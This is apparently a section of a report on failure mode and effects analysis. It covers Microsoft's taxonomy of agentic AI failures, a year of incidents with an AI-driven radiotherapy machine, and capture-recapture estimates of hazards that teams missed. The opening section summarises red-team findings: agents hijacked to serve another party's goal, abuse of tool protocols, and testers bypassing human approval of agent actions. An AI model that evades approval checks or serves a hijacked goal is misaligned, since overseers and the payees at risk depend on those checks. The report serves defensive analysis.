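### Microsoft's list after a year of testing

The analyses of the planning tool cover software that proposes a plan and waits. For agents that act, the best-documented revision is Microsoft's. In April 2025, its red team, which tests AI systems by attacking them, published a white paper listing the ways agents can fail. *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems* describes the work behind the list as an FMEA of current and future agentic systems. Microsoft drew on its own tests, had several of its departments review the list, and interviewed outside developers. The list separates safety failures from security failures, and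 failures that are new with agents from older ones that agents make more likely or more harmful.

In June 2026, after a year of testing deployed systems, Microsoft added seven categories to its taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems. *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) gives reasons for several of them. The earlier taxonomy had missed these hazards in more than one way.

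- Three categories follow largely from technology that spread after the first version: compromised third-party components, abuse of the protocols that connect agents to tools, and visual attacks on agents that operate a computer through its screen.
- Goal hijacking, in which an agent ends up serving somebody else's purpose, is a refinement. The first version covered compromised agents but did not distinguish this case clearly enough.
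- The remaining three are agents that gain too much authority from other agents, material early in a long session that distorts later decisions, and agents that reveal how they are built. Agents could already work together, run long sessions and describe themselves in 2025, so these look more like ordinary oversights.

Microsoft also says that the tests confirmed some of its predictions and disproved others, but it doesn't say which. A company that copied the first list into a worksheet therefore knows what to add, but can't tell which of the original entries to remove.

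Testers exploited the bypassing of human approval more consistently than any other failure, and the first version already included it. The year of testing added evidence of how easily it happens, though Microsoft describes the frequency only as "very high", without counts. Because the testers were trying to make the systems fail, their success rate would be a poor occurrence score for ordinary use. It is more relevant to detection. An invoice company that gives its approving clerk a low detection score should test whether the clerk still stops a payment when someone deliberately tries to get it through. Microsoft recommends generating the text that the approver sees from the actual tool calls, not from the agent's description of them.

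### A year with an AI-driven treatment machine

Microsoft's two lists cover agents in general. A more exact test would be to compare a published analysis of one deployed agent with what later went wrong. It is unclear whether anyone has published both an analysis and a record of later failures for an agent built on a language model.

*Re-evaluation of the prospective risk analysis* (Wegener, Käthner and colleagues, 2024) compared predicted failures with recorded irregularities for an AI-driven radiotherapy machine in Würzburg, Germany. The machine scans the patient before each treatment, proposes new outlines and calculates a new plan while the patient waits. A doctor then corrects the outlines and chooses the plan. Before the first patient, the hospital's team had listed 122 failure modes, based on training and test runs. In the first year, staff recorded 126 irregularities and caught most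 of them in routine checks. Of these 126, 66 concerned the adaptive treatments that the team had analyzed.

Many of the predicted failures happened or nearly happened, so the analysis was worth doing, but the team had not foreseen others. A few unintended clicks could stop some outlines from updating with the patient's anatomy. A target that just fitted the treatment field on the planning day could be too long for it on the day of treatment. Occasionally the machine could not produce a new plan. These problems were specific to one product, and a team that had never treated a patient with it could hardly have known about them.

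The team's own improvements caused problems too. Two of the six highest-ranked failures in the revised worksheet came from steps added to the workflow. For example, staff had to enter each completed treatment by hand in a second system, and they failed to do so at least 27 times in the machine's non-adaptive treatments. A payment key or an account check in the invoice pipeline deserves the same review after its first year.

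### Why teams missed these hazards

Some gaps reflect who took part. Of Gilmore and Rowbottom's 13 unpredicted incidents, six were delays and three were problems with appointment times. Their team had two oncologists, two physicists and three radiographers, but nobody whose main job was booking. One of the physicists had drafted a list of 34 failure modes beforehand, and the group added only four. A prepared list saves time, and the whole analysis took less than 30 hours of staff time, but it can lead people to check the listed failures instead of looking for others. Outside reviewers don't help much if they share the team's background. Three physicists wrote the 2019 analysis of the planning tool, and the six physicists at African hospitals who reviewed it found no substantial discrepancies with their own practice.

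Other missed hazards lay outside the boundary set before the analysis began. The map in the warfarin study covered only work that the service directly controlled. Earlier investigations there had identified communication with family doctors and other services as a key problem, but both groups' lists largely omitted it. Neither list covered hygiene when taking blood, or discrepancies between the electronic record and the paper record that patients carry. The FMEA group discussed whether patients understood their treatment, but set the subject aside because it didn't fit the method. Potts and colleagues recommend writing down such out-of-scope concerns and regularly reviewing whether the boundary should move. For the invoice pipeline, those concerns might include how suppliers protect their email accounts and how the bank handles payments it finds suspicious.

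Teams also tend to describe what people do without asking who is supposed to do it. A map might include the step "review the outlines" even if no one has that task. Such a failure ranked highest in Würzburg's revised worksheet. The doctor who knew the patient was unexpectedly away, and the outlines had to be corrected by a colleague who could operate the machine but didn't know the details of the case. An FMEA team can look for such failures by writing next to every safeguard the name of the person responsible and the name of whoever takes over during holidays. In the invoice company, this would quickly reveal whether the clerk thinks the checker model has verified the bank account while the developers think the clerk does.

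Some hazards come from technology that arrives after the analysis, so a better meeting would not have caught them. In April 2025, Microsoft could not have tested agents against tools that few companies used yet. Kornek and colleagues added a row to their analysis after their hospital began to try out an AI model that could mark an already treated tumor as a new target. Teams can catch such hazards only by repeating the analysis, preferably on fixed dates as well as after each change, because attackers and suppliers may adopt new tools while the company's pipeline stays the same.

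These explanations are made in hindsight, and several misses fit more than one of them. For example, Gilmore and Rowbottom's team might have mentioned delays if it had included a booking clerk, or if a facilitator had defined late treatment as a harm from the start.

### Estimating what nobody listed

When two groups analyze the same process separately, an analyst can use the overlap between their lists to estimate how many hazards both missed. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in a similar way. They catch some, mark them, release them and later catch another batch. If a third of the second batch has marks, the first catch was probably about a third of all the fish.

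Suppose the first group lists *n*₁ hazards, the second lists *n*₂, and *m* are on both lists. The first group found *m* / *n*₂ of the second group's hazards. If that is also its share of all *N* hazards, then *n*₁ / *N* = *m* / *n*₂, so

*N* ≈ *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*

Potts and colleagues used Chapman's version of the formula, which is more accurate for small numbers:

*N* ≈ (*n*₁ + 1)(*n*₂ + 1) / (*m* + 1) − 1

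If each partial match counts as half a match, the number of risks on both lists, *m*, is about 22.75. With lists of 72 and 61 risks, the estimated total is 73 × 62 / 23.75 − 1, or about 190. The two lists together contain about 110 different risks, so an estimated 80 are on neither list.

The estimate depends heavily on what counts as a match. It rises to about 258 if partial matches don't count and falls to 150 if they count fully. Two researchers first compared the lists independently, and their agreement was only moderate (kappa = 0.48).

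A more basic problem is that some hazards are easier to think of than others. Suppose a process has 100 hazards, and each group finds 90% of the 40 obvious ones and 10% of the 60 obscure ones. Each group then lists 42 hazards, with 33 on both lists, and the formula estimates a total of about 53. The combined list has 51, so the groups would conclude that they had missed about two hazards when they had missed 49.

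The estimate can also be too high. If one group consists of developers and the other of accounts staff, each will find hazards in its own field, and their lists will have little overlap. Two lists of 30 with three hazards in common give an estimated total of 239. The groups should therefore have a similar mix of people. The estimate also excludes hazards outside the map both groups used. For the warfarin clinic, the estimate of 190 leaves out most of the problems with family doctors, because neither group had much chance of listing them.

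For the two antibiotic teams, with about 50 failure modes each and 17 in common, the formula gives about 144 failure modes in total. Together they listed 83, so they would have missed 42%, close to the 41% of incidents that the teams had not foreseen. Much of the agreement is luck, because seven of the nine unforeseen incidents were the same failure, but the two methods at least don't contradict each other.

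The formula's estimate also depends on how many of the language models' suggestions repeated earlier entries. If the models had produced the 79 new failure modes and repeated 150 of the 290 from the 2021 analysis, the estimated total would be about 440, and the combined list of 369 would contain most of them. If they had repeated only 20, the estimate would be nearly 1,400. The models may also have learned from the published analyses in training, which would increase the overlap and make the list look more complete than it is.

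The invoice company can try this in an afternoon. It forms two groups, each with someone from accounts, someone from purchasing and a developer, and has them list failures separately before they see the existing worksheet. If one group lists 30, the other lists 24, and 12 are on both lists, the estimated total is about 59. The combined list has 42, so around 17 are missing and another session with different people is worthwhile. Almost complete overlap would not show that the company had found everything, since both groups might have listed only the obvious failures. In that case, it should instead review last year's complaints and the concerns it had set aside as out of scope.
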